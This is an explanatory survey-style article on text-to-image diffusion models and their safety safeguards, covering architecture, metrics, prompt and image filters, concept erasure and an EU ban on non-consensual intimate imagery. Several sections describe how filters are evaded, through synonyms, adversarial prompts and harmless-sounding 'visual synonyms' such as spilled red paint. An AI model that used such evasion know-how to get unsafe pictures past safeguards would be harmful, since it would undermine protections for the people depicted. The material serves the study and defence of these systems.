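# Text-to-image safeguards and their dependence on unsafe concepts specified in advance

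## How a prompt becomes a picture, and where a safeguard can act

Text-to-image models generate pictures from a written description, called the prompt. Researchers can download and study the weights (the numbers set during training) of some model families, including Stable Diffusion, which dates from 2022, and FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs introduced in August 2024. Developers train such models on vast collections of captioned pictures from the internet. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) point out that the models inherit the content of those collections, including explicit and private material. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from delivering sexual, violent or otherwise illicit pictures.

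Most safeguards start from an unsafe concept, such as "nudity", that their builder specified in advance. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that these safeguards miss harmless-sounding prompts that lead to the same picture. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of where a model turns words into picture content.

### From words to vectors

When Stable Diffusion 1.4 receives the prompt "a red bicycle against a white wall", a tokenizer first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder then turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. From then on, the model works only with the embeddings.

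Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced Stable Diffusion's design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They trained the text encoder together with the rest of the model. Stable Diffusion 1.x instead uses CLIP's pretrained text encoder unchanged (CompVis, *stable diffusion v1 1* model card). OpenAI trained CLIP on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to give a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings.

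"Similar" has an exact meaning here. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. In two dimensions, $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ both have length 5, so their similarity is $(12+12)/25=0.96$. The vectors $(3,4)$ and $(-4,3)$ are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. The vectors $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ have a similarity of exactly 1 because they point in the same direction, and length doesn't affect the result. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. In safety papers, "orthogonal" prompts are those with a similarity near 0, though authors often use the word loosely for "not very similar".

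### Removing noise step by step

The model generates a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, rather than its pixels, which is why Rombach and colleagues named the method latent diffusion. An autoencoder, which is a pair of networks, compresses pictures into latents and restores pictures from them. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the autoencoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position, so a 512 × 512 colour picture with 786,432 values becomes a 64 × 64 × 4 latent with 16,384 values.

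During training, developers take the latent $z_0$ of a real picture and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The value of $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ increases from 1 to $T$. A network called the denoiser, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, predicts the noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number and the text embeddings $c$. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and the true noise.

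Generation runs the other way. It starts from a latent $z_T$ of pure noise and repeats a step that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, worked out for pixels and that latent diffusion applies to latents:

$$z_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\right)+\sigma_t\,n$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a number just below 1 that sets how much noise step $t$ added, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to $t$. The bracket subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, and the factor in front rescales the result. The last term adds a little fresh noise $n$ of size $\sigma_t$, except at the final step. Ho and colleagues used $T=1000$ steps. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) showed that a network trained the same way can skip most of these steps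 and produce good pictures 10 to 50 times faster.

Their version of the step also brings out something useful to anyone who wants to watch a picture form. At every step, the noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished latent:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Suppose $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$, so that $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}=0.8$ and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}=0.6$. A latent value of 1 with noise 0.5 then becomes $0.8+0.3=1.1$. If the denoiser predicts the noise as 0.4, the estimate is $(1.1-0.24)/0.8\approx1.08$, close to the true value of 1. Early in the process the estimates are poor because little of the picture has formed yet.

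Once the last step has produced $z_0$, the autoencoder's decoder turns it into pixels in a single pass, and the bicycle appears.

### How the words reach the picture

In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that processes the latent at several resolutions and joins the results. The prompt enters it through layers of cross-attention, in which every region of the forming picture draws on the tokens most relevant to it:

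$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Learned matrices produce the queries $Q$ from the picture, with one row per region, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the text embeddings, with one row per token. The product $QK^{\top}$, where $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with rows and columns swapped, gives a score for each pairing of a region with a token. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query, keeps them from getting too large. Softmax then turns each region's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, a region where a wheel is forming might have scores of 2 for "bicycle", 1 for "red" and 0 for "wall". If we ignore all other tokens, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the region receives the three tokens' values mixed in those proportions.

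Each layer does this several times in parallel, in separate attention heads with their own matrices. With $M$ heads, the output of the layer is a sum:

$$\text{MHA}(Q,K,V)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{head}_m W^{O}_m=\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m$$

Each $\text{head}_m$ is the attention formula computed with that head's own queries, keys and values. The matrix $W^{O}_m$ converts the result into the layer's common format, and $v_m$ is head $m$'s contribution. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can measure or weaken one head without altering the others, and several newer defences depend on this. The U-Net also has self-attention layers, which use the same formulas but take their queries, keys and values all from the picture. These layers let one half of the bicycle match the other. Huang and colleagues analyse both kinds of layer together, on the grounds that both affect what the picture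 shows.

A denoiser that simply follows its training tends to honour the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replace the condition (a class label in their experiments, the prompt in a text-to-image model) with an empty one at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with it and without it. Generation then combines the two predictions:

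$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt and $w$ for the guidance strength. Kim and Qi write the same rule as the empty-prompt prediction plus $s$ times the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, where $s=1+w$. If one entry of the prediction is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, a scale of $s=3$ gives $0.2+3\times0.3=1.1$, which is much larger than both. Because the formula exaggerates whatever the prompt changes, pictures follow the words more closely and vary less from one random start to the next. Some defences reverse the subtraction to push the prediction away from an unsafe phrase.

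### Diffusion transformers

Newer models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which handles the picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model handles text. Stable Diffusion 3 divides the latent into patches of 2 × 2 positions and makes each patch a token (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*). In FLUX.1, a 1024 × 1024 picture becomes 4,096 tokens.

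The change in how text enters the model matters most for safeguards. Esser and colleagues objected that cross-attention feeds the denoiser a fixed text representation. They put text and image tokens into one sequence and let all of them attend to each other, so the text guides the image and its own representation can change in response. FLUX.1 also uses this joint attention. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a first group of blocks with separate weights for text and image, which interact only through joint attention, followed by 38 blocks that process both with shared weights.

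Black Forest Labs has published little else about the design, so much of what is publicly known comes from *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), an unofficial reading of the source code. FLUX.1 has two text encoders. T5, a language model from Google, supplies an embedding for every token, and CLIP supplies a single vector for the whole prompt, which adjusts the transformer's blocks. *SHIFT* (2026) also separates these two routes. A defence that cleans only the token embeddings would leave the CLIP route open.

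FLUX.1 is a rectified flow model, which mixes picture and noise along a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. Its network is trained to predict the velocity $v=\epsilon-z_0$, whereas older models predict the noise. At each step, $z_t-tv$ still gives an estimate of the finished latent.

Kim and Qi observe that defences which retrain one denoiser need changes or a redesign before they work with another. Yet much of the safety research still tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Huang and colleagues make it their main test model in 2026, "following recent work", and add Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1 as checks. This choice has a reasonable basis, because researchers need to compare new defences with older ones, many of which have published code for the older model. But it means that much of the evidence concerns an architecture that the leading open models no longer use.

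### Five places to intervene

The published files of Stable Diffusion 1.4 give a fairly literal map of where a safeguard can act. CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* has separate folders for the tokenizer, the text encoder, the U-Net, the scheduler (which holds the step formula), the autoencoder and a safety checker for finished pictures. Adding the training data, which comes before all of them, gives five places:

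| Place | What is available there | What a safeguard can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pictures and captions | Leave out unsafe pictures before training |
| Prompt | The user's words | Refuse or rewrite the prompt |
| Text encoder | Embeddings | Move unsafe prompts towards harmless meanings |
| Denoiser | Weights, attention heads, the half-formed latent | Edit weights, steer the steps, disable components |
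| Finished image | Pixels | Withhold or blur the picture |

The middle column largely determines what each kind of safeguard can catch. A prompt filter has only the words, while an image checker has the picture only after the model has finished generating it. Only the denoiser has both at once, and most research on defences concentrates there. Huang and colleagues sort existing defences into three families, which sanitise the input, cut the path from known unsafe words to pictures, or prune the components that carry a concept. Training-time measures fall outside that scheme, but developers use them. Batifol and colleagues mention classifier-based filtering and adversarial training against non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, but give no results.

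### Measuring success and damage

The basic safety measure is the unsafe-image rate, the share of generated pictures that an automatic detector flags. Papers usually call it the attack success rate. For nudity, the common detector is NudeNet, an open-source program that marks exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues count a picture as unsafe when a score reaches 0.5. For violence, they use a classifier built on CLIP, which gives the whole picture one score, and apply the same threshold.

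These rates mean little without the unprotected model's rate for comparison. On I2P, a widely used set of risky prompts, Huang and colleagues measured 0.45 for nudity with plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.33 with version 2.1. For violence, plain 1.4 reached only 0.13. Lowering the rate to 0.10 is therefore a large improvement for nudity on version 1.4 but a very small one for violence. Even a perfect defence will score around 0.02 if the detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures. NudeNet's makers also trained it on a fixed list of body parts, so the measurement, like most of the defences, depends on unsafe concepts specified in advance.

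Two further metrics estimate how much a defence harms ordinary use. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated pictures with real ones. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and FID measures how much the two sets differ in the average and spread of those features. For a single feature, it would be $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each set. Lower is better. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a picture and its prompt, often multiplied by 100, and higher is better.

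Neither CLIP scores nor FID can be easily compared between papers. Huang and colleagues report a CLIP score of 30.85 and an FID of 68.58 for plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 1,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Esser and colleagues report CLIP scores around 0.25 and compute FID on features from CLIP, so their figures are on a different scale. Even within one table, one measure can improve while the other worsens. In Huang and colleagues' nudity tests, an editing method called FMN raised the CLIP score to 31.23, above the unprotected model, but its FID worsened to 113.33. Its pictures matched their captions but were much less like real photographs. Because both measures average over everyday captions, a defence could spoil every picture of chopped tomatoes and barely change either score.

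## What it means for an unsafe concept to be exposed to a defence

In the abstract of *AEGIS*, Huang and colleagues describe existing defences as "largely organized around unsafe concepts explicitly exposed during filtering, editing, or localization". Localisation here means finding which parts of a model carry a concept. Their introduction repeats the sentence nearly word for word, but replaces "explicitly exposed" with "explicitly named".

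The second wording is narrower. A builder names a concept by putting a word such as "blood" on a list of blocked words. Training an image classifier on thousands of pictures of wounds exposes the same concept to the classifier, which doesn't depend on what the user typed and so may well catch blood under any prompt. Limiting the claim to named concepts makes it fairly easy to defend but leaves out image classifiers. Extending it to exposed concepts would cover nearly every safeguard in use, and it is much less obvious that all of these share a weakness.

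An exposed concept, in the wider sense, is an unsafe concept that the builder of a defence specified, in any form, when making it. Its anchor is the particular word, phrase or example that represents it inside the defence. For example, "violence" could be the exposed concept and the word "blood" its anchor. AEGIS also uses anchors, since Huang and colleagues compare the model's internal state during generation with what they call a "malicious anchor". Their proposal therefore still needs an anchor, but applies it in a different place.

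"Concept" is a loose term. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of methods for removing concepts from models, uses it for anything meaningful that a model can generate, including the Eiffel Tower, Van Gogh's style, freedom, violence and nudity. A single anchor represents the Eiffel Tower well because the tower has one look and one usual name, but violence can take many visual forms, and a person can describe a violent scene without using the word.

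### Four ways of specifying a concept

The easiest way to specify an unsafe concept to a defence is with a word or phrase. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted defences against nudity, violence and horror by the data each needs. ("NSFW" stands for "not safe for work".) Apart from cleaning the training data, they list ten methods, six of which need only text. A builder can give such a method the phrase "nudity, violence, horror", or tell it to treat "nudity" as an empty string. The method then acts on whatever the model learned to associate with those words, which may be more or less than the builder had in mind.

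A concept can also be exposed to a defence through example pictures. The remaining four methods on the list use pictures as well as words, but only MACE and SalUn use pictures of the unsafe concept itself. The other two, AC and SelfD, use safe pictures to teach the model what to draw instead, so the unsafe concept enters through words alone. According to Xie and colleagues, a method called Few-shot Unlearning needs only four real pictures per concept, but it struggles with abstract or entangled concepts such as "freedom" and "church". For child sexual abuse material, builders usually can't collect example pictures, because possessing them is a crime in most countries.

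When a concept is exposed through a classifier label, people sort many pictures or texts into categories and a network learns to reproduce their sorting. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 used a classifier to remove unsafe pictures from the training data, and OpenAI trained separate classifiers for pornography, violence and other themes for DALL·E 3. The label may be a single word, but the exposed concept depends on the annotators' decisions and the training, so two classifiers with the same label can classify the same input differently. Chen and colleagues compared several detectors with human judgements and found that MHSC was conservative and VQA more sensitive, and that detectors and people differed over abstract and artistic pictures.

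Finally, a builder can write a policy that states what is forbidden and what the exceptions are. A policy can include conditions that no word or example picture conveys, such as the age of the person shown or whether that person agreed. A person or a model must interpret the policy before it has any effect. Visual question answering (VQA) comes close to an automatic interpreter because it answers written questions about a picture, so its user can change the target by changing the text. Chen and colleagues chose VQA for their tests partly for this reason.

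In practice, the forms are mixed, sometimes inconsistently. Chen and colleagues wrote definitions of nudity, violence and horror. Three experts labelled pictures according to these definitions, and the labels determined which detector was used to evaluate the defences. Many of the defences had been given only a word or two. A defence built on the word "horror" was therefore tested against a definition its builder had never seen, and some of its measured failures may reflect a different definition of horror.

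### Unsafe prompts, unsafe concepts and unsafe pictures

Chen and colleagues adopt a definition of NSFW material as data that "if viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". They apply it to both text and pictures, so a prompt can be unsafe because of its words and a picture because of what it shows. The unsafe concept is the category that a defence is supposed to act on. The prompt's words, the picture's content and this category often do not match.

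The concept "nudity" arguably applies to an anatomical drawing of the reproductive organs. A crude filter would block words in the prompt, and a detector of exposed body parts might flag the image. But few people would call a textbook illustration unsafe, so a builder who wants to allow it has to specify something narrower than nudity.

A war photograph is harder to classify. A picture of a wounded soldier shows violence and could cause anxiety, so it meets the definition above, but newspapers print such pictures for good reasons. A generated picture doesn't record a real event, which weakens the case for it. Huang and colleagues point to realistic AI-generated scenes of violence and terrorist attacks in disinformation campaigns. The same picture might be acceptable in a film storyboard and harmful under a false headline, so the prompt and the image are not enough to judge whether it is harmful.

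A prompt for spilled red paint uses harmless words to describe a harmless concept. The model may draw a tin and a puddle, or a red spatter that most viewers would take for blood. Huang and colleagues call this kind of prompt a visual synonym, a harmless description whose picture resembles an unsafe one. The user may have wanted exactly what they typed, so intent doesn't distinguish the two outcomes either.

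Chen and colleagues tried to measure how closely unsafe wording and unsafe pictures go together. They generated 8,015 pictures from four collections of prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the experts labelled the pictures by majority vote. They also scored the prompts with Perspective API, a Google service that rates text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Every prompt from the message board 4chan scored above 0.8, while only about 1% of those from Lexica, a search engine for AI-generated pictures, reached 0.5.

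| Source of prompts | Nudity | Violence | Horror | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 27.3% | 33.2% | 34.3% | 75.8% |
| Lexica | 13.8% | 10.1% | 39.0% | 54.4% |
| I2P | 15.5% | 10.1% | 20.7% | 41.0% |
| 4chan | 15.0% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 23.1% |

The most toxic prompts produced the fewest unsafe pictures. Chen and colleagues suggest that many 4chan prompts are opinions that give a model little to draw, and conclude that word filters alone are inadequate.

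The conclusion is probably right, but this evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Toxicity measures how offensive a text is, not whether it describes something unsafe. The Template prompts, which contain explicit phrases for the three themes, produced by far the most unsafe pictures. Most of the gap between Lexica and 4chan also comes from horror, and the two are almost equal for nudity. So insulting language is a poor guide to unsafe pictures, while explicit description may be quite a good one. Toxicity scores can't show how often prompts without any such description lead to unsafe pictures.

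### Two sets of prompts

The problem becomes clearer with some notation. The same prompt gives a different picture from each random start, so it makes sense to speak of probabilities. Let $p(c)$ be the probability that the undefended model turns prompt $c$ into a picture that a chosen judge calls unsafe. For a threshold $\tau$, the unsafe prompts form the set

$$U_\tau=\{c : p(c)>\tau\}$$

Now suppose a builder makes a defence from a collection of anchors $A$. Let $R_A$ be the set of prompts that the defence reaches. The dispute over exposed concepts is about what lies in the first set but not the second:

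$$U_\tau\setminus R_A$$

For a prompt filter, $R_A$ is the set of prompts that the filter refuses. An edited model lowers the probability from $p(c)$ to $p_A(c)$ without refusing any prompts. We can then say that the defence reaches an unsafe prompt if $p_A(c)\le\tau$, and a harmless prompt if the edit noticeably changes the picture.

The set $R_A$ is normally much larger than $A$. A text encoder gives related words similar embeddings, so a defence with the anchor "nudity" may also reach "naked". A prompt that contains no anchor is therefore not enough to show a gap. Huang and colleagues need the stronger claim that a defence doesn't reach prompts that are worded very differently from its anchors but produce similar images. That claim has to be tested, and the answer may differ between kinds of defence.

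Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are in $U_\tau$. A defence reaches 110 prompts, 80 of them unsafe. Its coverage, the share of unsafe prompts that it reaches, is 80%, and the gap contains the other 20 unsafe prompts. It also disturbs 30 of the 900 harmless prompts, or about 3%, which measures its selectivity. Adding more anchors may shrink the gap, but the number of harmless prompts disturbed may well grow.

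The choice of threshold matters because a prompt that rarely gives an unsafe picture can still be likely to give one over many attempts. If a prompt gives an unsafe picture with probability $p$, the chance of at least one in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.05$ and $n=20$, this is about 64%, though most people would call such a prompt harmless after trying it once or twice. A service that generates millions of pictures therefore needs a low threshold, while a researcher looking for prompts that reliably produce a certain picture can use a high one.

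Published unsafe-image rates don't directly give the size of either set, because they average $p(c)$ over the prompts in a test. An average of 0.10 could mean that one prompt in ten always gives an unsafe picture and the rest never do, or that every prompt gives one a tenth of the time. With $\tau=0.5$, a tenth of the prompts are in $U_\tau$ in the first case and none in the second. Telling the cases apart takes many pictures per prompt. Chen and colleagues generated 20 for each Template prompt, three for each from 4chan and Lexica, and only one for each of the 4,703 prompts in I2P. One picture gives very little information about $p(c)$ for its prompt, though the average over thousands of prompts is still informative.

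Any measurement of the gap has two further difficulties. First, $U_\tau$ depends on the judge. The anatomical drawing is in the set if the judge is a body-part detector, but probably not if the judge is a doctor. Second, nobody can list all the prompts in $U_\tau$, so every test uses a sample that someone collected or wrote. Random samples of ordinary prompts would contain few unsafe ones. A sample of visual synonyms, or of harmless things that become harmful together, concentrates on places where a researcher expects a gap, so it can show that the gap exists but not how much of $U_\tau$ falls into it.

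### Why builders start from exposed concepts

Given these problems, one might ask why builders don't simply make models safe in general. Part of the answer is that training needs a target. Methods that retrain a model minimise a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the builder wants. For removing a concept, the loss usually has two parts:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{erase}}(C_{\text{target}})+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(C_{\text{retain}})$$

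The first part falls as the model stops responding to the target prompts $C_{\text{target}}$. The second rises if the model's behaviour changes on the prompts $C_{\text{retain}}$ that it should still handle normally, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Xie and colleagues give the second part for AdvUnlearn, one of the text-only methods, as

$$\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb E_{c\in C_{\text{retain}}}\left[\lVert\epsilon'_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

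This term is the average squared difference between the noise predictions of the edited model, $\epsilon'_\theta$, and the original, $\epsilon_\theta$, for the same noisy picture $x_t$. Without target prompts, the builder would have only this term to minimise, and the best way to do that is to leave the model unchanged.

Localising a concept requires a contrast between prompts that contain it and similar prompts that don't. A researcher can compare each attention head's average response to the two groups to find which heads carry the concept. If one head averages 0.9 with the concept and 0.2 without it, while another averages 0.5 in both cases, the first is a candidate and the second isn't. But if every prompt in the first group contains the same unsafe word, the comparison may pick out heads that respond to the word and miss others that help draw the same thing when it is described differently.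 Huang and colleagues make this objection to existing pruning methods. The approach also assumes that the model represents different concepts at least partly separately, an assumption Xie and colleagues state for concept removal generally. If blood and ketchup share internal features, comparing prompts can't fully separate them.

Builders also have to preserve harmless content, which requires them to draw a line between it and unsafe content. Chen and colleagues mention that the developers of GLIDE, an early model from OpenAI, removed all pictures of people from its training data. This removed a lot of unsafe material without anyone having to specify what made it unsafe, but it also removed much of what people want pictures of. A builder who wants to keep portraits, swimmers and surgeons has to define what counts as nudity.

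Testing depends on exposed concepts as well. Chen and colleagues measure success by the erasure proportion:

$$\text{EP}=\frac{N_{\text{origin}}-N}{N_{\text{origin}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{origin}}$ is the number of pictures from the original model that a classifier assigns to a theme, and $N$ is the number from the defended model. If the count falls from 400 to 100, EP is 0.75. Someone must define the theme before either set of pictures can be counted. The result can also vary a lot with the choice of judge and prompts. On all of I2P, Chen and colleagues' experts found nudity in 15.5% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, about a third of the rate that Huang and colleagues measured with NudeNet. The two groups may have used different selections of prompts, so the detector may not account for the whole difference.

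For these reasons, some kind of specification is hard to avoid. It is often a single word, mainly because a word requires no annotation, no storage of disturbing pictures and very little time.

### A legal category: the EU ban on intimate imagery

Platforms and legislators also decide by category what a model must not produce. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. One concerns AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. The other concerns systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts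 applying* (2026).

The second prohibition is a good example of an exposed concept written as policy, and it differs considerably from "nudity" as researchers use the word. The recitals, which explain the articles, list the body parts that count as intimate. They define realism as a credible depiction of the person's face, voice or body, even in an unrealistic setting, and exclude cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. The ban doesn't cover an anatomical drawing of nobody in particular or a nude picture of an invented person, although NudeNet would flag the nude picture. Medical simulations of an identifiable patient are lawful with consent, and the recitals allow exceptions for diagnosis and treatment when the patient is unable to consent. The ban doesn't cover violence, so it doesn't apply to the war photograph or the red paint.

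Two identical pictures can differ in legality because only one was made with consent, and a technical safeguard can't detect this by analysing the prompt or the pixels. The recitals therefore call for a means of collecting and demonstrating consent in systems intended to make intimate pictures.

The ban prohibits providers from marketing a system whose purpose is to make the prohibited material. It applies to other systems only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Examples in the recitals include data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and content classifiers. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking foreseeable misuse and circumvention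 into account. Users violate the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material, so generating it by accident isn't a violation.

None of these conditions refers to the wording of the prompt. A provider who blocks every explicit request could still be in breach if innocent-looking requests reproducibly gave the same pictures and the provider had not taken adequate measures to prevent this. In the notation above, the legal test concerns $U_\tau$ and how far a defence reduces $p(c)$ for its members, not the list of anchors. But the regulation gives no value for $\tau$, and a developer and a regulator could interpret "sufficiently reduce" as very different rates. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission is taking comments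 on draft guidelines for the bans until 8 January 2027.

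## Filtering prompts, embeddings and finished images

The public release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 came with a checker for finished pictures. The checker computes the CLIP embedding $e_x$ of each picture and compares it with a fixed set of concept embeddings $c_1,\dots,c_K$. Every concept has its own threshold $\tau_k$, and the software withholds the picture if

$$\cos(e_x,c_k)>\tau_k\quad\text{for at least one }k$$

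With a threshold of 0.20, for example, the checker would withhold a picture whose similarity to the concept is 0.23 and deliver one whose similarity is 0.17. CLIP's embeddings of pictures and captions are comparable, so a builder can define the concept with a phrase, turn the phrase into a vector and compare pictures with it directly.

The formula isn't limited to one kind of harm, but the filter's list of concepts is, and the release documented that list poorly. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) found that the filter targets sexual content and ignores violence and gore. A picture of a wounded soldier would pass whether or not the user disguised the request, because the builders never specified violence.

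Some later filters check the prompt or its embeddings instead of the finished image, while others use image classifiers trained on more kinds of harm.

### Detecting unsafe prompts

Checking the prompt takes little compute because a refused request never reaches the denoiser. The crudest check is a list of blocked words. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) tested one on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so a filter that let everything through would have an accuracy of 0.5. The list's accuracy was 0.805 when the unsafe prompts contained the listed words, but it fell to 0.549 after a language model replaced those words with synonyms.

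Latent Guard also checks prompts against a list of unsafe concepts, but it compares meanings instead of spellings. Liu and colleagues began with 578 harmful concepts and had a language model write unsafe prompts for each. The model then rewrote every unsafe prompt as a harmless one with the same subject, for example by changing a man being murdered to a man being kissed. They trained a small cross-attention layer on top of CLIP's frozen text encoder, with queries from the concept and keys and values from the prompt. The layer gives most weight to the words in the prompt that relate to the concept, and produces an embedding $h_{p,c}$ of prompt $p$ conditioned on concept $c$.

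The training is contrastive. It pulls the concept's own embedding $h_c$ towards prompts that contain the concept and pushes it away from all other prompts, including the harmless rewrites. In use, Latent Guard blocks a prompt if

$$1-\cos(h_c,h_{p,c})<\gamma\quad\text{for at least one listed }c$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Checking a prompt against all 578 concepts takes about a millisecond. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which Liu and colleagues tested as an alternative, needed 0.383 seconds.

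| Accuracy | Listed word present | Synonym instead |
|---|---|---|
| Word list, 578 training concepts | 0.805 | 0.549 |
| Latent Guard, 578 training concepts | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| Word list, 145 new concepts | 0.895 | 0.482 |
| Latent Guard, 145 new concepts | 0.867 | 0.824 |
| Language model, 578 training concepts | 0.747 | 0.764 |

Liu and colleagues obtained the lower pair of Latent Guard and word-list results by replacing the list with 145 concepts not used in training. Latent Guard did almost as well with the new list, so an operator can add a concept without retraining. In the earlier notation, the set of prompts it reaches, $R_A$, extends well beyond the anchors $A$.

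The synonyms in this test were harmful words themselves, however, because Liu and colleagues had asked for substitutes as severe as the original, such as "brutalization" for physical abuse. "Spilled red paint" isn't that kind of synonym for blood, and a text encoder won't necessarily place the two close together. The test therefore shows that an embedding filter recognises a harmful meaning in new words, but not whether it recognises harmless phrases that produce harmful images.

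Latent Guard also depends heavily on its list of hundreds of concepts, which someone has to think of. On Unsafe Diffusion, a set of prompts that other researchers had collected, its accuracy was 0.794 with the full list, 0.600 with half of it and 0.548 with a tenth. The drop would have been smaller if nearby concepts could easily substitute for missing ones.

Latent Guard's effect on harmless prompts is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues generated pictures from the Unsafe Diffusion prompts that it let through, and counted each blocked prompt as a blank picture. Image classifiers flagged 2.9% of the pictures, against 31.5% with the word list. Since so few pictures were flagged but about a fifth of Latent Guard's decisions on these prompts were wrong, many of the errors were probably harmless prompts that it blocked, although some unsafe prompts may have got through and happened to give harmless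 pictures. Liu and colleagues also chose the threshold separately for each dataset, an advantage that a real service wouldn't have.

Leaving the harmless rewrites out of training lowered the AUC on synonyms from 0.914 to 0.607. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance.) But Liu and colleagues had asked for rewrites that were clearly positive in tone. A filter that learned to separate murder from kissing may still misclassify a hard negative such as stage make-up, a harmless request whose picture resembles something unsafe.

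Two other detectors examine the prompt's embeddings, which the image model acts on, rather than the words that a conventional text filter reads. This matters for adversarial prompts, in which someone has optimised the text to look meaningless or innocent while its embedding still carries the unsafe meaning. *GuardT2I* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to translate the embeddings back into ordinary sentences, which a moderator can then inspect. Yang and colleagues report that it beats OpenAI's and Microsoft's commercial moderation tools by a significant margin on adversarial prompts. *SafeGuider* (2025) looks in particular at the embedding of the marker that ends the prompt. This embedding summarises the whole text because each position in CLIP's text encoder can draw on all earlier ones.

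Both approaches address prompts whose wording differs from the meaning the encoder extracts. In a visual synonym, the two match. If *GuardT2I* perfectly translated the embeddings of a prompt for spilled red paint, the result would be a sentence about spilled red paint. A rule that classified this sentence as unsafe would need information about how such pictures tend to turn out, which the sentence doesn't contain.

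### Retraining the text encoder

A developer can change how the text encoder represents a prompt instead of refusing it. The denoiser then receives embeddings with a safer meaning, and the user still gets an image. Huang and colleagues call this text encoder alignment and class it with external filters as input sanitisation, because both act before the denoiser runs.

Safe-CLIP is a retrained version of CLIP for which the builders used matched descriptions, an unsafe one $u$ and a safe one $s$ of a similar scene. If $E$ is the original encoder and $E'$ the retrained one, a simplified loss for this kind of training is

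$$\mathcal L=\big[1-\cos(E'(u),E(s))\big]+\lambda\big[1-\cos(E'(s),E(s))\big]$$

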